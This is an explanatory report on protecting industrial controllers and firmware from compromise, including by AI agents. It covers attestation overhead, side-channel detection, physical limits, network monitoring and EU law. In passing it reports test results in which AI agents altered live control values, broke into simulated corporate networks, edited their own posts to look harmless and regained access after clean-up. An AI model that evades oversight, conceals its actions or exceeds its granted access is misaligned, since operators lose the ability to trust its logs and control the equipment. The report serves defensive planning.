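| EILID | A small custom addition to the chip | A 16-bit processor on a reprogrammable chip; timing from simulation | 7.35% on average, 2.6% to 13.2% across seven programs |
| RunPBA | Arm Cortex-M85 or M52 | Full system only in simulation; timing of the processor feature on a Renesas board | 1.1% and 4.7% on average in two sets of tests, 28% in the worst test |
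| PEARTS | An Arm microcontroller with TrustZone-M, which separates protected code from the rest | A Cortex-M33 chip with FreeRTOS, a common operating system for small devices | 10.6% to 19.8% with one task, up to 26.8% with eight |

These percentages come from different programs and chips, so they don't show which design is fastest. RunPBA's figure may be too high for ordinary firmware, because the researchers switched off compiler optimizations that would have removed many of the function calls the feature has to check. PEARTS is the closest to practical use, since it ran in full on a chip that anyone can buy. EILID requires chipmakers to make a small change to their products, which added 5.3% to the processor's logic.

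EILID and RunPBA check the path a program takes, but not the data it works with. Jakkamsetti and colleagues explain why, using the example of a loop that counts to 100. To protect the counter, the device would have to save its value 100 times and check it 99 times, and a small chip would not have the resources to do this for all its data. PEARTS protects a function's data from other software on the chip, but not from a flaw in the function itself.

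This matters a great deal for control of physical equipment. The agents in PLCBench changed only live values, so every check described so far could have passed during all 75 successful runs.

### Detection without the firmware's cooperation

Some methods look for side effects of unwanted code instead of checking the code. A processor's hardware performance counters record events such as completed instructions and wrongly predicted branches. In a 2024 master's thesis, *Software Unclonable Functions for IoT Devices Identification and Security*, Alshehhi trained a model to recognize malicious activity on small connected devices from these counts. The model's accuracy ranged from 83.77% to 96.47%.

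Even at the higher figure, most alarms in routine use could be false. If an owner checks 1,000 devices, one of which has an implant, and the method is wrong 3.5% of the time for both clean and infected devices, it would produce about 35 false alarms and probably one real one. The malicious activity in the thesis was also conspicuous, such as flooding a network with traffic or scanning it. An implant that is mostly inactive would be much harder to recognize. Since software on the device reads the counters, altered firmware might also be able to change the numbers.

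An owner can also check a device by measuring its power use, which does not rely on the firmware to make the measurement. A separate instrument on the supply line records how much current the device draws, and a computer compares the pattern with one from a known clean device. But the method needs a reference for each model and workload, and a small implant may change power use by less than the normal variation.

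An owner can also check a PLC by comparing the physical process it controls with what should happen. *Code Integrity Attestation for PLCs using Black Box Neural Network Predictions* (2021) describes methods that predict how a controller should affect its sensors and equipment, then look for differences from the actual behavior. In the tank example, the pump should start when the level falls below the target. If it doesn't, the fault could be in the firmware, the control logic or a live value.

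This approach needs no special hardware or access to the firmware, so it is attractive for old PLCs. It also covers the live values that attestation misses. But it requires an accurate model of the plant, and it can't find an implant that has not yet affected the process. It may also mistake a worn valve for an attack. It works best alongside attestation, since each covers changes that the other can miss.

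### Old controllers, tight deadlines and missing reference copies

Equipment already in service is the largest obstacle. An owner usually can't add a trustworthy root of trust with a software update, because an intruder who could replace the firmware might replace the update too. Joia Neto and colleagues note that attestation without special hardware exists but depends on strict assumptions about what an intruder can do. With a typical service life of 10 to 15 years, a controller installed in 2026 without a root of trust will stay in use until the late 2030s or longer.

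The owner of such a device can sometimes switch it off and read its memory chip directly with separate equipment. This avoids relying on the firmware, but each check requires an outage. Many microcontrollers also keep their firmware inside the main chip and block outside reading.

Even a controller with the right hardware is limited by timing. Suppose its program takes 8 of every 10 milliseconds. An overhead of 7.35%, EILID's average, would raise this to 8.6 milliseconds, which still fits. An overhead of 26.8%, PEARTS's highest, would raise it to 10.1 milliseconds, and the program would miss its deadline. Resetting the controller in response to an attack can be just as disruptive, because the process it controls has to continue safely during the restart.

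Some PLCs run for decades, and Das and colleagues expect that a signature method chosen today will still be in use when quantum computers become practical. A device that can replace its stored keys can switch to a new method or recover from a leaked signing key, but according to the NIST draft, replaceable keys may be easier to tamper with.

A TPM's permanent memory can also wear out over such periods. Das and colleagues assume it can take 500,000 writes. If a PLC recorded every report there, once a second, the memory would wear out in less than six days. For the memory to last ten years, the PLC could record at most one in every 631 reports.

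Finally, the verifier needs to know the correct digest. PLC firmware is usually proprietary, and manufacturers may be unwilling to give access to it. Some Siemens PLCs can compute a checksum of their control logic, but it does not cover the firmware. Owners without a reference copy can record a device's current digest, or compare several devices of the same model and version. The first method can detect only later changes, and the second fails if someone has altered all the devices in the same way.

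The list of expected digests also needs protection. If an AI agent can both update the controllers and edit the list, a match is no longer independent evidence that the firmware is right. Owners who use agents for maintenance should prevent them from accessing the verifier.

### How many devices support these checks

The available figures suggest that support for firmware checks is patchy, especially in industrial equipment. Forescout's 2022 study *OT:ICEFALL*, which disclosed 56 vulnerabilities in products from ten manufacturers, has the most detailed figures for such equipment. Of the systems it analyzed, 62% accepted new firmware over Ethernet, but only 51% had authentication for this. Authentication can mean just a password, which protects less than a signature does.

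None of the systems supported signed control logic. On 52% of them, the logic ran directly on the processor as machine code, so an intruder might be able to run harmful code without changing the firmware, and even a perfect firmware check would miss it.

These figures are more than four years old, and newer models may be better. The researchers were also looking for products with weak designs, so the sample probably makes the industry look worse than it is. The study does not give the share of PLCs that support secure boot or remote attestation.

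A signature check can't protect a device from a known flaw in firmware that the maker signed. Nino, Lu and colleagues (2024) collected 8,432 firmware files for microcontrollers, 3,692 of them unique, from devices with chips from at least 11 makers. In *Unveiling IoT Security in Reality*, they report a lack of firmware protection, publicly known flaws, and rare use of standard security measures. Updates are also slow. *CROSSCON* cites an analysis of about 1.06 million connected devices whose firmware was 19.2 months old on average.

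Security certification is not a reliable guide for buyers, because 74% of the affected product families in Forescout's study had some form of it. An owner has to ask the maker which checks a particular model performs and whether they are on by default. The signature checks at the Polish wind and solar farms were off by default.

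## Which other defenses matter most?

Owners get the most protection from keeping controllers off the internet and fitting mechanical or hardwired limits to the equipment. Both measures work on old equipment and don't depend on the controller running the right firmware. People who run AI agents can help most by giving an agent no network route to a controller unless the agent's job requires one.

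The table sorts the main defenses by which of the five conditions each one blocks.

| Condition | Defenses | Suitable for old controllers? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the device | No internet connection; a divided network; a gateway that lets data out but nothing in | Yes | Forgotten modems, USB drives and contractors' laptops |
| Write to it | A physical write switch; read-only access for agents; human approval of changes | Only some have a switch | Operators still need to change live values |
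| Have the change survive | Offline reference copies; tested replacement devices | Yes, while spares exist | The copy may already contain the unwanted change |
| Have it go unseen | Network monitoring and logs that the agent can't alter | Yes | Somebody has to respond in time |
| Gain something | Mechanical and hardwired limits; manual operation | Yes | Limits prevent extremes but don't keep a service running |

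### Closing the routes to the controller

Taking a controller off the internet removes the route that attackers used against Unitronics PLCs in 2023 and American water systems in 2026. *Frontier AI*, advice from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency (NCSC-NZ), describes reducing exposure as one of the most effective steps an organization can take, especially for OT and old systems. The owner first has to find out what is exposed. Scanning services show some of it, but a controller with a mobile modem may have an internet address that the owner doesn't recognize, so someone may have to visit each site and look for modems.

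Many small utilities need remote access because one operator looks after several sites. They often use a VPN, an encrypted connection into the network, with a shared password, but anyone who has the password can try to connect to every device. Forescout recommends brokered access instead, where a server checks each user and opens only the connections that the user's job requires.

Network segmentation divides a plant's network into zones and allows only approved connections between them. It could have stopped the attack on the smaller Polish heat plant. If each device on the private mobile network had been able to contact only the grid operator, the attackers could not have reached the plant's PLC from the wind farm.

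Firewalls usually enforce these divisions, but they run software, and the intruders who attacked Cisco's customers took control of it. A one-way gateway is harder to defeat because it has a light transmitter on the plant's side of an optical fiber and only a receiver on the other. Data can leave the plant, but no command can return through the gateway, whatever software runs at either end.

One-way gateways also rule out remote control and remote updates, so they suit a power station with staff on site better than an unstaffed pumping station. They protect only the connection where they are installed. Stuxnet reached Natanz on USB drives, and a gateway between the Polish plant and its office network would not have blocked the mobile modem.

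### Physical write switches

A physical write switch blocks changes until somebody turns it at the device. If the switch disconnects the write signal to the memory chip, no software can override it. If it only signals the firmware to refuse changes, altered firmware can ignore it, as Triton's altered firmware would have done. Buyers need to ask the maker which kind of switch a controller has.

Even a good switch usually leaves live values open to change, because operators adjust them all the time. It can therefore stop an implant without stopping the kind of interference that PLCBench tested. At remote sites, every update requires a trip, so staff may be tempted to leave the switch open. The control room should therefore get an alarm when it is in the wrong position.

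### Why physical limits work on a compromised controller

Suppose an intruder has complete control of the PLC that fills a water tank. The pump can deliver at most 20 liters per second, and an overflow pipe near the top of the tank can carry 25 liters per second to a drain. The intruder can waste water and electricity by running the pump nonstop, and can show the operators false readings. But the tank won't spill over, because the pipe can drain water faster than the pump supplies it.

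A closed tank also needs a relief valve. A spring holds this valve shut until the pressure inside is high enough to push it open. The valve contains no software, so nobody can change its opening pressure over a network.

The overflow pipe limits the level as long as

maximum inflow ≤ capacity of the overflow pipe.

This condition does not depend on the firmware, so the limit holds even if the controller is completely compromised. But the owner has to keep the condition true. If someone later installs a pump that delivers 30 liters per second, the inflow will exceed the pipe's capacity by 5 liters per second. With 9,000 liters of space above the pipe, the tank would spill over after 30 minutes.

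In PLCBench, the goal was to keep a tank more than 85% full. A large enough overflow pipe at the 80% level would have made that practically impossible, however capable the agent.

Electrical limits work similarly. A float switch can cut the pump's power circuit when the water gets too high, so a command from the PLC to keep pumping has no effect. A temperature switch can do the same for a heater. Programmable safety controllers can handle more complicated dangers, but intruders have attacked such controllers in Saudi Arabia. A plant should therefore not rely on them alone where a simple switch or valve would do.

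Physical limits have gaps too. An overflow pipe doesn't help when an intruder stops the pump, as happened in Braham. Staff then need a manual switch that runs the pump without the PLC. Fixed limits can also miss damage that builds up gradually. Starting a large pump every minute can burn out its motor without overfilling the tank. A hardwired timer can enforce a rest between starts, but only if an engineer anticipated this danger. Relief valves can stick, so they need regular testing.

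These limits mainly block the fifth condition, because they reduce what an agent could gain by controlling the equipment. They also weaken threats, so an intruder who threatens to flood a building from a tank has very little leverage if the tank has a good overflow pipe. But the intruder could still use the tank's PLC as a relay to other machines, as happened with the PLC in Poland.

### Monitoring that doesn't depend on the AI system

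A network monitor is a separate computer that receives a copy of the traffic on the control network. It can show that an unfamiliar machine has contacted a PLC, or that a PLC is receiving new firmware, even if the agent's own logs do not. This method works well in plants because controllers exchange the same kinds of messages with the same few machines every day. General network monitoring also raised the alarm in AISI's tests, but only after the agents had been active for days.

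The agent must not have administrator rights on the monitor, or it could erase the evidence, even by mistake. The connection that copies the traffic should carry data in one direction only, so that the monitor doesn't become another route into the plant.

Network monitoring doesn't show what is happening inside a device, and it misses changes made through a cable plugged directly into the controller. It also can't verify that the readings in the traffic are true. Stuxnet, for example, replayed old readings. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors or their own senses. Staff could check a compromised PLC's readings the same way, with an ordinary pressure gauge on the pipe.

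An alarm is useful only if someone responds quickly enough. If a utility's staff leave at 5 p.m. on Friday and return at 9 a.m. on Monday, its network is unattended for 64 hours. Constantin reports that in AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into the whole corporate network.

Forescout suggests that owners decide in advance which defensive steps software may take without human approval, and how staff can reverse them. Disconnecting remote access is a good candidate for automation if the plant can run without it, because staff can reconnect it later. Stopping a pump automatically is riskier because a false alarm would cause the outage the owner wanted to prevent.

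### Reference copies and spare devices

An offline reference copy is a copy of a device's firmware, control logic and settings that the owner keeps disconnected from every network. An agent with access to the plant's computers can't alter it. The owner can use it to check or restore a suspect device.

The most recent backup may contain the intruder's change, since intruders such as Volt Typhoon can have access for years before anyone notices. Owners should keep a copy from when the plant went into service and make another after each approved change. To restore a copy, they also need the right version of the programming software, its license and the correct cable. For a 15-year-old controller, these may be harder to find than the program.

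Staff should save any evidence the device still holds before restoring anything. An advance plan could include copying the logs; the smaller Polish heat plant lost its logs by resetting its PLCs.

If the owner can't check a device's firmware, replacing the device is the safest way to remove any malicious code hidden in it. Replacement also deals with bricking, but only if a suitable device is available. A spare may have the wrong firmware version or fail to run the old program, so engineers should test it during a planned outage.

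The number of people available to replace controllers matters as much as the number of spares. If replacing the PLCs took five hours per site, including the drive, two crews working eight hours a day would need five days to cover Plymouth's 16 compromised sites, and Braham's tower held enough water for two days.

### What operators of AI agents can do

CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote their principles for AI in OT with seven other agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The agencies advise owners to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it for the job, assign clear responsibilities, set up testing, and build in human oversight and failsafes. The principles apply to AI that owners install themselves, but most of the advice on access would also limit the damage if someone else took control of the agent.

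The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system. A server outside the control network receives the sensor readings, and the AI system reads them there without a standing connection into the plant. This is enough for many useful jobs. The agencies give the example of a system that has read-only access to the plant's data and predicts when equipment will need maintenance.

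Read-only access needs to be enforced outside the agent. Many PLCs accept changes from any computer that can reach them, so telling the agent not to write to them is weak protection. A gateway that forwards read requests and blocks everything else is much stronger.

Some agents will need to make changes, and requiring approval for every change to a live value may be impractical. The gateway can instead limit which values an agent can change and keep each within a safe range. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise caution with AI that directly controls equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice. They also say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

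Human approval is much easier to require for firmware changes because they are rare. A plant that updates each of its 200 controllers twice a year would need 400 approvals a year, fewer than two per working day. Each approval should cover one file, identified by its digest, for one named controller and a set period, and a separate system should refuse anything else. Otherwise an agent could get approval for the right update and install it on the wrong controller. The approver should also see more than the agent's own summary.

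*NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, an Infosecurity Magazine article, reports a warning from British and allied agencies that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review. Forescout worries that a defensive team that must approve every response may fall behind an automated attack. Requiring approval for firmware changes fits with both concerns, since a defensive system can cut a connection in seconds without permission to rewrite a controller.

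Logs should go immediately to a computer that the agent can't administer. In AISI's tests, an agent edited its own public posts to look harmless, so an agent shouldn't keep the only record of its work. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging the AI system under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. Investigators could then tell whether the agent or an engineer loaded a program. Network traffic should be recorded too, because a script that sends thousands of messages to a PLC may appear as only one line in the agent's tool log.

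After an incident, the first step is to cancel every password and token that the agent could have read. OpenAI's agents returned after the first clean-up without using a firmware implant, so checking chips while leaving working credentials in place would be a waste of effort. The clean-up should also include firmware wherever the agent could have written to it. On a physical server, that means the system firmware, the BMC and components such as drives and network cards. If the agent only had an account on a cloud service, checking firmware is probably unnecessary.

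The agencies also want a plant to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control when its AI system fails, which takes practice. They warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need in an outage. Those skills limited the harm in Ukraine and in American towns.

### Evidence that the basics work

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's conclusion that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness. Their tools work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run, but they are noisy and easy to detect. The agency warned that this might change if developers put more emphasis on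 stealth.

The NCSC's statement is informed by its work helping organizations that have been attacked, but it isn't a measurement of how often the basics succeed. The agency can describe only the attacks it has seen, and noisy ones are the easiest to see. The statement also covers organizations in general, most of which don't run industrial equipment.

Other evidence supports this. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four American companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, and that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. A different administrator password was enough to save some computers at the Polish wind and solar farms.

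### Would the basics stop a more capable agent?

One week after the NCSC's statement, AISI published its results for Zero Energy, and they cast serious doubt on relying on good practice alone. The simulated company followed many recommended practices. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin. GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in every time, at a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took a median of 42.6 hours, at a median cost of $429.

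The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which argues that progress in AI changes the risks for every organization. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the agency considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic standards. The NCSC also cautions against concluding that AI can reliably defeat any well-protected organization.

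The two statements are compatible because the November statement covered attacks by people using cheap, widely available tools, while AISI tested the strongest models with their safeguards off. The gap may close soon. KBY Technologies cites AISI's estimate that models with downloadable weights trail the best ones by four to six months, and the NCSC expects comparable hacking ability in such models during 2027.

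AISI's test had no security team, so it doesn't show whether the models could have avoided detection or kept their access in a live network. Those are two of the five conditions. The NCSC thinks such attacks would probably be detectable, but detection helps only an owner who can respond within hours.

More capable agents are likely to weaken software defenses much more than physical ones. A password, a firewall or an updated program protects a network only until someone finds a mistake in it, and agents are getting better at finding mistakes. A physical gap between networks, a spring-loaded valve or a one-way optical link has no software for an agent to exploit. These physical defenses are not absolute, since an agent might still persuade someone to connect a laptop.

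This matters particularly in plants because some of the NCSC's advice doesn't suit them. The agency wants organizations to install security updates on internet-facing systems within hours, but a plant may have to wait weeks for an outage before it can update a PLC. Many PLCs can't be updated, scanned or monitored by their owners, and the NCSC advises replacing such systems or taking them off the internet.

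### What standards and laws require

IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards for securing industrial control systems. It has separate parts for plant owners, system installers and component makers. Owners divide a plant into zones, assess the risk to each one and choose a security level from 1 to 4. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

Each level describes the kind of attacker that a zone should withstand. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks by people with simple methods, few resources and general skills. Level 3 covers more sophisticated attackers who know industrial systems. From level 2 upward, the part on components requires embedded devices to check that updates and start-up firmware are authentic.

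AI agents make this scale harder to use, because a person with few resources can now get industrial knowledge from a model. An owner who chose level 2 for a zone because skilled attackers seemed unlikely should probably reconsider. The NCSC similarly says that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets legal duties for makers of products with digital elements, which include most connected devices and their firmware. It covers products sold in the EU wherever their makers are based. The act became law in December 2024, but its duties begin in stages.

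| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| September 11, 2026 | Makers must report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents |
| December 11, 2027 | The remaining duties apply, including secure design and security updates |

The reporting rules are already in force. Under the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, makers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about an exploited flaw or a severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, or within a month for an incident. The reports go to a national incident response team and usually to the EU's cybersecurity agency at the same time, so an owner won't necessarily hear about a flaw within 24 hours.

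Brombach (2026) notes in *CRA Reporting* that these rules also cover products already on the market. An incident inside the maker's own development systems counts if it could compromise customers' devices. For example, if an intruder or an AI agent could have inserted code into firmware updates, the maker might have to report the incident even before finding a changed device.

From December 2027, makers must also sell products with secure default settings and protect programs and settings from unauthorized changes. Rules like these might have prevented some of the damage at the Polish wind and solar farms. *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions*, a 2025 summary by Danish Standards, adds that makers must list the software components in a product and fix vulnerabilities without delay. The act largely lets makers choose their methods based on their own risk assessments, so it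 does not guarantee secure boot on every PLC.

A European Union law (2024) requires makers to provide security support for at least five years, unless they expect the product to be in use for less time. Makers of longer-lasting equipment must take its expected life into account. Because a controller may run for 15 years, buyers should ask for the date support ends before they sign a contract.

The act's main weakness is that it mostly exempts existing equipment. Apart from reporting, its duties generally don't apply to products sold before December 11, 2027, unless someone substantially modifies them later. A PLC that a plant buys in November 2027 could still be running in 2042 without the protections the act requires for products sold from that December 11 onward.

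The Cyber Resilience Act regulates what makers sell, but owners have duties under other laws. The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states had to apply from October 2024, requires many operators in sectors such as energy and water to manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents.

### Cost, downtime and old equipment

Several of the most effective defenses cost little more than staff time, so they are practical even for small utilities that may not be able to afford the rest. These include closing an unnecessary remote connection, changing a default password, turning a controller's key switch to run mode and storing a copy of the control logic offline. One-way gateways, continuous monitoring and new controllers are much more expensive, and a town with one water operator won't build a monitoring center. Losing remote access also has a continuing cost, because somebody has to drive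 to each site.

In *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 announcement, the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed and calls for investment. It expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. That is a good argument for spending more, but a small town would still have to find the money.

AI could reduce the cost of testing defenses. PNNL used it to quickly reconstruct an attack on a simulated water plant, which researchers can repeat after changing a defense to see whether the change worked. Anthropic says PNNL ran the simulation in summer 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, a much weaker model than those now available. But PNNL also had a detailed simulation of the plant. Few utilities have one, so most would need a shared laboratory or a supplier to run the tests for them.

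Downtime is a stronger objection to some defenses than to others. A monitor that only receives copies of traffic can often be installed without stopping the process. Changing a firewall may interrupt a connection that nobody knew the plant needed, so engineers should record existing traffic before they block anything. Installing a new float switch or relief valve usually requires an outage, but most plants already schedule maintenance, and doing the work then adds much less disruption than a separate shutdown.

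Most network and physical defenses leave the controller unchanged, so old equipment is a weak reason to reject them. An overflow pipe, for example, works equally well with a PLC from 1998 or 2026. Age does limit recovery, because the manufacturer may no longer sell a matching spare. The owner could buy used spares while they are still available, or test a newer model before the old one fails.

Owners with a limited budget should start with controllers that are reachable from outside and run equipment that has no physical limit. If such a controller must remain remotely accessible, adding a brokered connection and a simple hardwired cut-off would probably reduce the risk more than replacing it with a newer model that is just as exposed.
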